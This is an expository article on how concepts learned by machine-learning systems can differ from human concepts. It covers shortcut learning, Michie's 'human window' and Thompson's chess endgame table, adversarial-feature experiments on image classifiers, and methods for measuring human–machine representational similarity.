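# Human Understanding of Machine-Learned Concepts and the Risk of Misunderstanding

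## What does it mean for a person and a machine to have different concepts?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. As it learns, the program comes to treat some cases alike and others differently, whether they are medical scans, loan applications or chess positions. Its groups may not be the ones a person would make. People who rely on the program may be unable to understand it, or may wrongly think they do, and either can cause harm in a hospital or a control room. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, was writing about this gap between machine and human knowledge by 1980, well before the neural networks that now make it a practical concern.

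### Concepts, representations and mental models

There is no agreed definition of a concept. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (2024) sorts the competing accounts in philosophy, cognitive science and machine learning into four families, each with its own mathematics. This section uses a working definition in which a concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that groups cases together and helps in deciding what to do about them. It is close to the definition that Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used to study the chess program AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. In their example, someone who understands what a beak is can use it to identify birds. They require a concept to be useful for some task and minimal, meaning that irrelevant information has been removed. They test a concept by checking whether passing it on to another person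 or program helps the recipient do the task.

An internal representation is the form in which a system holds information between input and output, and it need not contain concepts. In 1961 Michie and Roger Chambers built a machine out of 304 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for one layout of the board. The machine's moves were random at first, and its wins and losses gradually shifted the odds towards moves that worked. The boxes are the internal representation, and anyone can inspect them. A human player has the concept of a fork, a move that makes two threats at once, and can apply it to a new layout. The matchboxes hold a separate record for each layout and have no unit that covers forks in general.

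The third term, mental model, means a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. A driver who expects cruise control to brake for a stopped lorry has a mental model of it, whether or not the car would brake.

### A program that learns the wrong "ripe"

Suppose a tomato grower wants a program that can tell ripe fruit from unripe in photographs. The grower takes eight photographs and labels them. Software reduces each photograph to two numbers between 0 and 10, one for how red the fruit is and one for how yellow the light is. The grower happens to photograph the ripe fruit in the packing shed, under yellow lamps, and the unripe fruit in the greenhouse, by daylight. The grower takes photographs 9 and 10 after the program has finished learning.

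| Photograph | Redness of fruit | Yellowness of light | Grower's judgement | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | ripe | ripe |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | ripe | ripe |
| 3 (a yellow variety) | 2 | 8 | ripe | ripe |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | ripe | ripe |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | unripe | unripe |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | unripe | unripe |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | unripe | unripe |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | unripe | unripe |
| 9 (new) | 1 | 8 | unripe | **ripe** |
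| 10 (new) | 9 | 2 | ripe | **unripe** |

The simplest thing a program can learn from the first eight rows is a rule with a cut-off. The program tries each possible cut-off on each measurement and counts the mistakes. The best cut-off on redness, somewhere between 4 and 7, gets photograph 3 wrong because that tomato is ripe without being red. A cut-off of 5 on the light makes no mistakes, so the program learns to output "ripe" whenever the light is above 5.

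A decision tree is a series of such questions, in which the answer to one determines which comes next. To grow a tree, the program picks the question that best separates the examples by kind, uses it to split them into two groups, and repeats this within each group until nearly all the examples in a group are of the same kind. On the grower's photographs, the program would stop after the first question, which is about the light.

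A neural network can start from the raw pixels. It has layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The weights start out random. During training, the program compares the network's output with the grower's label, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the change, and goes on to the next photograph. The numbers the units produce for a given picture are called activations, and they are the network's internal representation of that picture. A network could easily come to depend on the lamps just as the rule does, but the dependence would be spread across a great many weights, so no line in the network would read "yellowness above 5".

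The program's labels match the grower's on all eight familiar photographs. They would also match on the next thousand, as long as ripe fruit goes to the shed and unripe fruit stays in the greenhouse, and an accuracy test on photographs from that routine would give a score of 100%. But if someone puts a green tomato under the lamps in the shed, the program labels it "ripe", and it labels a red tomato still on the vine "unripe". This is a concept mismatch, a difference between how a person and a machine divide up the same situation. It was there from the start, but the shared word "ripe" hid it.

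The program did what it was asked to do, which was to find the rule with the fewest errors. American Science's *AI doesn’t ‘see’ the way that you do* describes the general problem: developers grade these systems only on whether the label is right, so a system can rely on shortcuts that work in training and sometimes fail outside it. The human concept is more stable because the grower also knows that a ripe tomato is soft, smells sweet and will not keep, and none of that changes when the lamps go on. University of Richmond Magazine's *AI’s vision problem* makes the same point about elephants, which people learn about in connection with animals, size and habitats. The article also separates this problem from value alignment, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. A program could have exactly the right goal and still group things in an unfamiliar way.

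### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, a researcher at Google, used two overlapping circles to compare human and machine concepts in *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR. One circle, H, contains what humans represent, and the other, M, contains what a machine represents. Some concepts lie only in H, some only in M, and some in both.

Lampinen and Greff (2025), of Google DeepMind, give an example from the human-only region. A vision system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car might still miss that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal.

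The standard example for the machine-only region is a move in the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. Kim used the match in the keynote, according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), and Schut and colleagues cite the move as knowledge unique to the machine. The move is only suggestive evidence, because Schut and colleagues also list computing power among the possible sources of superhuman play, and a strange, strong move could come from calculating further along familiar lines. A better demonstration would be to extract a concept from the machine and show that people can learn it, which Schut and colleagues later attempted with chess grandmasters.

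In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share will turn out to differ on careful inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single activation that OpenAI researchers found in a language network in 2017. Its value tracked fairly well whether a text was favourable or unfavourable, and the name stuck. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the researchers had found a machine concept that partly coincides with the human one, and that a new word for it would remind people of the difference.

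The tomato program supports them. Anyone who had seen only the first eight photographs would have counted "ripe" as a shared concept, and only photographs 9 and 10 show that it isn't. Whether a concept counts as shared therefore depends on which cases someone has tested.

Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that the gap will close without help because larger models trained on more data will keep increasing the overlap between human and machine concepts. They argue that this trend held while machines were approaching human ability, but that a machine that surpasses people must be doing something people do not yet know how to do. Their argument seems right for concepts that only machines have, but it is less convincing for everyday concepts, where more varied data might well correct a particular error. For example, a few thousand photographs of ripe tomatoes in daylight would probably correct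 the error in the grower's case.

### Three kinds of misunderstanding

A mismatch between human and machine concepts is often harmless. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, accepted that a manager whose scheduling program does better than a human planner has little reason to examine how it works. But a mismatch can cause three kinds of problems when someone has to intervene or decide whether to trust an output.

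Sometimes a person knows that they cannot tell what the machine represents. Michie and Johnston imagine two supervisors who must take over an automated control system if it malfunctions. When the system does something bizarre, they cannot tell whether it is broken or has found a good move that they would never have thought of. The system cannot explain itself, so they must guess, and they may override a sound decision or allow a disastrous one.

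In other cases the person wrongly believes they know what the machine represents. The grower was in this position after eight photographs. It is arguably worse than the supervisors' position, because the grower has no reason to check. Experts can make this mistake too. Hewitt and colleagues think that researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts inside networks. They argue that if anyone had really located a concept of safety inside a model, the teams who train models to be safe would surely be using it. This doesn't necessarily follow, since those teams might have practical reasons to prefer better training data anyway, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who announces such a discovery.

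A machine can also learn something other than what the person meant. Michie and Johnston describe the user of an early computer who leaves out a comma, sees the whole command fail, and protests, "It was obvious what I meant!" A learning system is given examples instead of a command. The grower meant "fit to eat", but the eight labels fitted the lamps perfectly, so they did not rule the lamps out.

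The grower's case involved two of these failures in succession. The program learned something the grower did not mean, and the grower then took its output at face value. The two failures need different repairs. Displaying the learned rule would have shown the grower what the program was using, but would not have made the program any better at recognising ripe tomatoes. Training on new photographs in mixed lighting might have corrected the concept, but a neural network would have remained just as hard to interpret.

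### Knowing the mechanism and predicting the behaviour

"Understanding a system" can mean knowing how it works or knowing what it will do, and a person can have one without the other. An assistant in the packing shed who has never seen the program's code may notice that it labels everything under the lamps "ripe", and then be able to predict every output. An engineer with a complete list of a large network's weights has the whole mechanism, but may still be unable to predict its output for the next photograph without running it.

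Hewitt and colleagues emphasize that researchers can already follow the exact computation that turns a network's input into its output, yet hardly anyone regards this as understanding the network. Similarly, biologists have mapped the complete wiring of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map has not been enough to explain how the worm works. Michie and Johnston made a similar complaint about programs that choose by looking ahead through branching possibilities. Such a program can print everything it considered, but the printout might run to a hundred million entries.

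Some researchers nevertheless hold that the proper goal is to describe the mechanism as exactly as possible. Hewitt and colleagues ask whether such a description should stop at layers, individual units, the silicon or the atoms. This is a serious objection for very large networks, but not for the tomato rule, because a person can read its mechanism in a second and see the problem at once. Size seems to separate the two kinds of understanding, and Michie tried to define the limits with his idea of a "human window", a range of memory and calculation within which people can follow a program.

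Prediction alone is also limited, because success in familiar conditions may not carry over to new ones. The grower could have predicted the program's answers correctly a thousand times under the old photographing routine and still had no basis for predicting its answer for a green tomato under the lamps. The assistant understands that the program goes by the light, which leaves out nearly all of the mechanism but covers cases that nobody has tried, because the assistant's mental model now contains the program's concept instead of the grower's.

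### The Kopec and Michie report

*Mismatch between machine representations and human concepts: dangers and remedies* (1983), by Danny Kopec and Donald Michie, is an early work on the problem. Kopec was a chess International Master who had taken a doctorate in machine intelligence under Michie at Edinburgh. Michie had already written *Problems of the Conceptual Interface Between Machine and Human Problem-Solvers* (1980). He used "conceptual interface" to mean a layer through which people and machines could exchange knowledge in concepts that both can use.

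The report was a policy document, number 9 in a series from the European Commission's FAST programme. CORDIS's *FAST programme* explains that the initials stand for Forecasting and Assessment in Science and Technology. The programme analysed scientific and technological change from a long-term perspective, and the Commission's list of publications from its work between 1978 and 1991 has more than 400 items.

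In the reading list of their 1984 book, Michie and Johnston, one of whom co-wrote the report, describe it as an analysis of the social dangers of extending "brute force" computing to complex human affairs. Brute force here means relying on massive calculation or storage in place of concepts. They add that the report reviews the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and other cases, and proposes remedies. Its concern was therefore wider than machine learning, since a program that has learned nothing can still be impossible to follow.

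In *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge*, Vlaanderen (1994) called these mismatches obvious and remarked that the literature on artificial intelligence had paid them little attention. Vlaanderen identified four mismatches in expert systems, which are programs that engineers build from the knowledge of human specialists. People and programs organise knowledge differently. People express it in ordinary language, while programs need formal rules. Specialists leave much of what they know unsaid, while a program needs all of it stated. And people and programs are such different kinds of system that comparing them feature by feature may be fruitless. The knowledge in an expert system comes from a person, who can be asked what a term was supposed to mean, but there may be no such person when a program has formed its categories from data.

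## Why did early researchers fear that machines would become impossible to follow?

Michie's main example of a machine that nobody could follow was a chess program whose knowledge did not come from human players. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed it at a conference of the International Federation for Information Processing in Toronto in 1977. It played only the ending in which White has a king and queen and Black has a king and rook. Chess players had known since the eighteenth century that White should win this ending, except in a few special positions, but they had generally thought the win was easier than it is.

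### Thompson's table

Thompson's program worked out the best move in every possible position without any advice from him about how to play. There are about four million positions if mirror images count only once.

The program worked backwards, because a finished game is easy to judge. It began with the positions in which White has just given checkmate or safely taken the rook. Then it found every position from which White could reach one of these in a single move, and marked it as a win in one. Next it looked for positions with Black to move where every legal move led to a marked position. Any position from which White could reach one of those in a single move was a win in two. The program repeated these steps until a full pass marked no new positions, and the positions still unmarked were draws.

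Each won position had a depth, the number of moves White needs against the best defence. The greatest depth in this ending is 31. When defending, the program looked up the current position and made a move that delayed the loss as long as possible. The table worked like Michie's matchboxes on a much larger scale.

### Why two masters could not win

Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to beat the table in Toronto. Berliner was a former world correspondence chess champion, and Day was the champion of Canada. They played the side with the queen, and every position they faced was theoretically won. According to Michie and Johnston, they still could not win, even after many attempts.

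Players of this ending learn never to separate the king and rook, since a queen can often fork them when they stand apart. The program repeatedly separated them, because the table contained narrow escape routes that no rule of thumb covered. The masters found this defence bizarre and kept missing the best reply.

They wanted to know the idea behind it, but the only answer anyone could give was "It's in the table." Thompson could have added that a certain move delayed defeat for, say, 23 moves and the alternatives for only 22. That would have correctly explained why the program chose the move, but the masters still would not have known what to do next. A chess teacher would have talked about aims, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, but the table did not record aims. Michie's account from that October, which Van Emden and Vellino quote in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*,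 concludes that the problem was the lack of a conceptual interface.

The story mixes two problems, difficulty and opacity. A win that takes up to 31 accurate moves would be hard against any perfect defender, even one who could explain every move. Berliner and Day's failure shows only that two strong players lacked the concepts they needed, and people later found some. After computers had solved the ending, the grandmaster John Nunn divided White's task into four phases, which were driving the enemy king towards an edge and then breaking down three defences in turn. Players also learned that Black's rook can often stand safely far from its king if it is on the same diagonal as the white king, because the queen has trouble forking it there.

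Walter Browne, another grandmaster, played two games against the table in 1978, with Thompson's chess machine Belle defending. Both started from positions of depth 31. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne could waste at most 19 moves. Haworth, in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, checked each of Browne's moves against a table. Browne wasted 27 moves in the first game and had to accept a draw. He then prepared exhaustively, wasted exactly 19 in the second game, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

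Browne seems to have learned through study what the table could not explain, but the evidence is thin. Haworth describes a fallible player by a competence number, *c*. The chance that a player with the queen moves to a given position of depth *a* is proportional to *a*⁻ᶜ. When *c* is 0 the player moves at random, and when *c* is very large the player almost always makes the best move. With a *c* of 20, roughly Browne's level, a player is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a position of depth 20 as one of depth 21. Haworth first treated six values of *c* as equally likely, then after each move raised the probability of the values that best predicted it. The final estimates for the two games were similar, although Browne made progress in the second game at stages where he had stalled in the first.

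Luck may have helped too, because Belle apparently chose at random between moves that were equally good against a perfect opponent. It had four such choices in the second game and picked the move that was hardest for a fallible opponent only once. Haworth suggests that better choices might have produced a second draw.

Stronger evidence that people's mistakes in this ending follow a pattern comes from *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992), which analysed how people play it and which rules of thumb they use. Jansen then wrote a program that combined the table with this information to set people harder problems. Players made larger errors on average against it than against a standard table program. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in the players' own concepts, which the program could exploit.

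### The human window

Michie and Johnston built a general argument on the Toronto games. They first observed that most practical knowledge can be written as questions paired with answers. The price of computer memory was falling fast, and stores of a trillion bits already existed. They expected engineers to fill such stores with answers wherever a problem was hard to solve but easy to solve in reverse. For example, a schoolchild who finds square roots difficult could square every number that might come up, then look up the results backwards.

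A huge table of facts would be irritating at worst. A chemist might ask why a reading indicates a certain compound and find only that the table lists them together. Michie and Johnston compare this to the complaint by Plato's Socrates that a reader who questions a written text gets the same answer every time. But a table can also pair situations with actions, as Thompson's did, and people may then need to decide whether to stop an action they do not understand, as the two supervisors in the previous section must.

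Instead of using a table, a program can search ahead by trying each possible move, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on. This takes little memory but a great deal of calculation. Unlike a table, the program can produce a full explanation of its choice, but the printout would be too long for anyone to read. Michie and Johnston cite the accident at Three Mile Island, where they believe the operators made more mistakes because they faced so many alarms and readings.

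A look-up table therefore gives people too little to follow, while an exhaustive search gives them too much. Michie's human window lies between the two, where a person could meet the program's demands. Michie and Johnston give these estimates of human capacity, with a margin of error of about 50%. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| Human capacity | Estimate |
|---|---|
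| Information through any one input or output channel | 30 bits per second |
| Information that a person can store by the age of 50 | 10 billion bits |
| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 per second |
| Items in short-term memory | 7 |
| Time to reach an item in long-term memory | 2 seconds |
| Speed of recalling the parts of that item | 3 per second |

Someone who spent ten seconds on each of the four million positions in Thompson's table would need 40 million seconds, or about 463 days without sleep, to see every entry once. A search is no easier to follow. If it examined 100 million positions and a reader could judge 18 of them every second, the printout would take 64 days to read and would explain only one move.

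A student could not learn the table, mainly because it contains no patterns that would let them learn many entries at once. Storage is a smaller obstacle. Picking out one position from four million takes about 22 bits, and specifying the move takes about five more, so the whole table comes to roughly 110 million bits. That is only about 1% of the lifetime capacity that Michie and Johnston allow.

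People rely on such patterns to get round their limits. Michie and Johnston describe how Alexander Aitken, a mathematician at Edinburgh, multiplied 987,654,321 by 123,456,789 in his head. Aitken saw at once that 81 times the first number is 80,000,000,001. He multiplied the second number by that, which is easy because of the zeros, and divided the result by 81. The method needs a little stored knowledge and a little calculation, and anyone can follow it once they have seen it. Chess masters similarly draw on a vast knowledge of past games. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that they consider about thirty positions before a move, no more than ordinary players do.

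Experiments support this part of the argument, at least as an account of human limits. The human window is less certain. Michie and Johnston draw it as a band on a diagram, but they do not measure where it begins and ends for any task, or show that every task has one.

### What the trade-off costs

Van Emden and Vellino make the idea more precise by comparing four kinds of program that could play Thompson's ending perfectly. They ask whether a person can see why each program works and could carry out its steps.

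| Program | Memory | Calculation | Can a person see why it works? | Could a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of every position | Most | Least | No | Yes |
| Search through the whole game | Least | Most | Yes | No |
| Rules that link kinds of position to moves | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
| Rules that link kinds of position to goals, with a short search for each goal | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Yes |

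Anyone could use Thompson's table if he printed it like a telephone directory, but they wouldn't understand the entries. The full search uses only the rules of chess and the fact that what is good for one player is bad for the other. A person can easily check that the search is correct, but loses track after a few layers of moves and replies when trying to carry it out. Van Emden and Vellino define the human window as the range of methods that a person can both understand and carry out.

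Intermediate goals save much of the work of a search because the number of positions grows so fast with depth. With ten choices at each turn, a search twelve turns deep ends in a trillion positions. Three searches of four turns each, one for each goal, end in only 30,000 in total.

Van Emden and Vellino then argue that human-style concepts can be economical. They imagine plotting every program that plays the ending on a graph of memory against calculation. The programs that no other program beats on both counts form a curve. It bends inwards, towards low memory and low calculation, because the extremes are wasteful. A slow search becomes much faster if it stores a few results that it would otherwise recalculate, and a little data compression makes a huge table much smaller. Computers can be plotted on the same graph, with a separate curve for each price, since a buyer can trade memory for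 speed. The cheapest computer that can play the ending has a curve that just touches the curve of programs, and the two meet nearer to the rule-based programs than to either extreme.

This reasoning about shapes is sound, but the diagrams are sketches, not based on measurements of actual programs. It also assumes that arbitrarily weak computers are sold at arbitrarily low prices. As van Emden and Vellino acknowledge, even the cheapest real computer can now hold Thompson's whole table, so nobody has a financial reason to replace it.

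The argument is stronger for the full game of chess. Chess has an estimated 10⁵⁰ legal positions, so a table using ten bytes for each would need 10⁵¹ bytes, while a complete search would take far too long. Michie (1982), in *High-Road and Low-Road Programs*, described this class of problem, in which no program is both small enough and fast enough to be practical. Programmers mostly left such problems alone for roughly the first twenty years of computing, partly because a human expert could usually supply an acceptable answer.

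Because of problems like these, engineers have to look for something between a table and a search, but they do not have to use human concepts. In van Emden and Vellino's scheme, the rules fall inside the human window because they group positions by criteria that people understand. They suggest that machine learning could find the criteria, but criteria that save memory and computation may still be ones a chess player would not recognise. A neural network can be far smaller than a table of every case and far faster than an exhaustive search, and still be impossible to follow. Van Emden and Vellino do not know how to place neural networks on their graph.

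### Should a machine work in whatever way suits it?

Michie and Johnston use "technomorphic" for the view that a machine should solve a problem in whatever way is most efficient for it. The case for this view is strong, because brains and computers have such different strengths that the best method for one is unlikely to be the best for the other. Meteorologists cannot solve weather equations in their heads, and it would be odd to build that weakness into a forecasting program. Michie and Johnston accept this argument as far as efficiency goes.

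They reply that machines should be judged on more than efficiency because people have to work with them. They believe that a program tuned purely for efficiency cannot easily share concepts with its users, so they would sacrifice some performance for transparency. They consider this loss acceptable because computers keep getting cheaper relative to people.

They accept that a program that does a fairly simple job can remain opaque, but they insist on the human window if a task is so complex that a person and a machine must solve it together, or if lives or the economy depend on it. As an example of working together, Van Emden and Vellino describe a chess program that finds a better move than the one a grandmaster has in mind. The grandmaster will probably not change plans just because the program displays the move, but might if it could give reasons.

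Making programs understandable may sacrifice more than Michie and Johnston allow, because cheaper hardware can make up for a slower program but not necessarily for a less accurate one. They describe a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could not explain its conclusions. They credit it with the potential to save lives, but report that doctors used it only under pressure from higher authority. If making the program explain itself reduced its accuracy, some patients might die as a result, but doctors might ignore an opaque program even when it was right. The choice depends on which of these would do more harm, and Michie and Johnston have no figures for either.

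Van Emden and Vellino argue that programs built on human concepts are also the most efficient. If they are right, there is no dilemma, because someone who cares only about efficiency will choose those programs anyway. Michie and Johnston say that efficiency and human understanding are irreconcilable. The two views cannot both be right about the same task, so the amount of efficiency lost by keeping programs understandable probably has to be measured case by case.

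Michie and Johnston reject the obvious compromise of keeping the efficient program and giving it a friendlier display. They compare it to handing out powerful telescopes to people in Dover who want to see the Eiffel Tower, which is hidden by the curvature of the Earth. In their view, the program itself must represent the problem in a form that its user would recognise. Rule-based expert systems were a start, because they explained their results in the specialist's own concepts. In the journal *Zygon*, Michie refused to call any program an "expert system" if it could not explain itself in terms an expert could relate to, however valuable its decisions were.

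The claim about front ends is right about Thompson's table in one sense, because a display can't show reasons the table doesn't contain. But Nunn's four phases came from outside the program. People can sometimes work out an explanation by studying what a program does, even if the program provides none. Michie and Johnston also overstate their case when they say people's mental structures cannot change. In the same chapter, they hope that chemists will build new theories from inscrutable tables, and by 1988 Michie was proposing to judge learning programs by what they could teach people.

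### From chess to air traffic and missiles

Michie and Johnston also predicted in the chapter that the computers of the 1990s would become unusable if engineers kept adding power to the same kinds of design. They blamed economic stagnation on complexity, which they suggested had begun in the previous decade to grow faster than people's ability to understand it. They warned that by 2500 or 3000 people might live in automated cities like fleas on the backs of dogs. They had no measure of complexity or understanding to support the economic claim, and the computers of the 1990s turned out to be widely usable.

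Their air traffic control scenario has a firmer basis. American planners wanted to enclose very powerful databases and scheduling programs in what Michie and Johnston call giant "black boxes". Michie and Johnston imagine supervisors who find that the system has sent East Coast flights to Dallas or grounded harmless aircraft for no apparent reason. It is fairly easy to tell whether a police officer directing traffic is drunk, but the supervisors would have no comparable way to tell whether the system was working properly. The scenario is invented, but researchers at the University of Illinois had already reported that operators of computerised air traffic control had serious trouble telling what was going on.

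In the other scenario, an air defence system reports that twenty Russian missiles are approaching. Michie and Johnston argue that the officer in charge must be able to ask what makes the system "think that" before launching a counter-attack. They want its decisions to be "refutable" as well as open to inspection, so that a person who finds a bad reason can overrule the decision.

False alerts had gone out to United States forces three times within eight months in 1979 and 1980. The first happened because an operator loaded a training tape by mistake, and the second because a single chip failed. The third was apparently a deliberate attempt to reproduce the chip failure. The command centre cancelled all three within minutes. None came from a strategy too strange for people to follow, so they are weak evidence for the danger that Thompson's table illustrated. A conceptual interface might not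 have helped with the training tape. Unless it identified the source of its data, it would have listed the missiles on the tape and given the officer a clear and reasonable explanation of an attack that was not happening.

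## How far do the concepts of today's neural networks differ from ours?

Thompson's table stored a separate entry for each position and held no concepts. A neural network can't work that way, because to label a new photograph it has to rely on something the photograph has in common with those in its training data. Training must therefore give it some way of grouping cases, and researchers can now measure how closely those groups match the ones people use.

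### Why training can produce concepts that people lack

Because training only reduces errors, it makes no difference whether a person could see what the network relies on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set this out formally for a task with two classes, where each input x has a label y of +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if

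average of y · f(x) > 0

which means that f tends to be high for one class and low for the other. People do not come into the definition. Ears and tails have no special standing in training, and any other feature that predicts the label equally well will do.

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has little to do with what people meant it to learn. The yellow lamps in the packing shed were a shortcut. The grower could see the lamps once someone pointed them out, but other useful features are too faint for anyone to see.

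Researchers discovered these through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. Such examples had been described in neural networks by 2014. Many researchers thought they were flaws caused by statistical flukes in the training data or by the huge number of pixel values in a picture. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the alterations changed real features that people cannot perceive, and devised an experiment to test this.

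### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then picked a new class for each training picture and adjusted the pixels, within a tight limit, until the network assigned the picture to that class. The network might now classify a photograph of a dog as "cat", although a person would still see the same dog. They relabelled the photograph "cat". To a person, the resulting collection looked full of wrong labels.

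Finally, they trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network would have learned nothing about cats and scored about 10%, the same as guessing. They repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet, a much larger collection.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
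|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same new class for every member of an old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row has the lowest scores but is arguably the best evidence. In that version, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. But the new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned mostly from the alterations. The random version is slightly less conclusive because some visible evidence for the new class can leak into the altered pictures, although the leak appears to be small.

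Ilyas and colleagues call a feature robust if it stays useful after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ to each input:

average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

The features the new network learned were useful but not robust. Such features also help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another trained separately, since both have probably learned the same ones. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures, the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

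An explanation of an ordinary network in human terms, such as ears and tails, will leave out features the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to such a network unless we change how the network learns.

### What later work has shown

Later experiments narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the fragile features with training methods that do not use labels, such as learning to restore a picture from noise. On one collection, the fragile features gave about 65% of the accuracy of ordinary pictures when both were used in labelled training, but only 14% when both were used with the noise-removal method. Robust features gave 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues therefore regard the fragile features as shortcuts that suit one kind of training. Some adversarial examples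 do not use predictive features at all, as Ilyas and colleagues had allowed, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) classes these as bugs.

The fragile features matter in practice. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images. On tissue images, a network that could learn only from the fragile features was 59% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing. They also tested adversarial training, which discourages reliance on fragile features. In this method, the program repeatedly makes the small changes to the training pictures that most increase the network's error, and adjusts the weights to get the altered versions right. Adversarial training cut accuracy on ordinary tissue images from 89% to 76%, but raised it from 25% to 46% on images that were blurred, noisy or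 otherwise degraded, so its value to a hospital would depend on which kind of image the hospital expected. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs on which fragile features mislead ordinary networks, so the harm can occur without anyone tampering with a picture.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features left after adversarial training are the ones people use. They took four adversarially trained networks and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of the networks put it in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture. On the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each network matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3%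 of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time.

The networks' scores are better than they look, because the test forced the four scores to average about 50%. People had only two options and the two networks being compared always disagreed, so every choice agreed with exactly one of them. The scores do show that none of the four networks matched people much better than the rest. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. On average they agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap may well be smaller on everyday photographs, since Reznik and colleagues built these pictures to cause disagreement.

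### How researchers measure the difference

Class labels give only a rough comparison, because two systems can use the same label for different reasons. Researchers can also compare which things each system treats as similar. In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one that belongs least with the others. For a network, researchers take the activations for each picture as a list of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. The network's odd one out is the picture that remains after the two most similar are paired. Random guessing would match a person's choice one time in three.

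Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, uses all the distances between objects. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, apply it to pairs of networks. If the activation lists for objects i and j are aᵢ and aⱼ, the distance between the objects is

d(i, j) = 1 − (aᵢ · aⱼ) / (|aᵢ| |aⱼ|)

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. The researcher ranks all the pairs of objects from closest to farthest, once for each system, and then correlates the two rankings. For m pairs with no ties,

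score = 1 − 6 × (sum of D²) / (m(m² − 1))

where D is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A score of 1 means that both systems put the pairs in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are opposite. To compare a network with a person, the researcher can use the person's similarity ratings as the second set of distances.

Suppose the objects are a lizard, a dog and a fern. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that one vision network placed lizards close to some plants because of their texture, colour or background. With invented distances, the calculation might go like this:

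| Pair | Person's distance | Person's rank | Network's distance | Network's rank | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Lizard and fern | 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and fern | 0.8 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2 and there are three pairs, so the score is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. In the odd-one-out task, the person would pick the fern and the network would pick the dog. A person and a network can therefore have a moderately good score and still disagree about whether a lizard has more in common with a dog or a fern.

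### What a high score does not prove

The lizard score could easily be luck. Of the six possible ways to arrange the network's three objects, half would score 0.5 or higher. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) use shuffling as a general correction for luck. They shuffle the objects 200 times, find the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and treat that score as the new zero.

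Many raw similarity scores rise with the size of a network, even when the networks being compared are unrelated. On several common measures, two unrelated networks get a positive score that grows with the number of activations per picture, relative to the number of pictures. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

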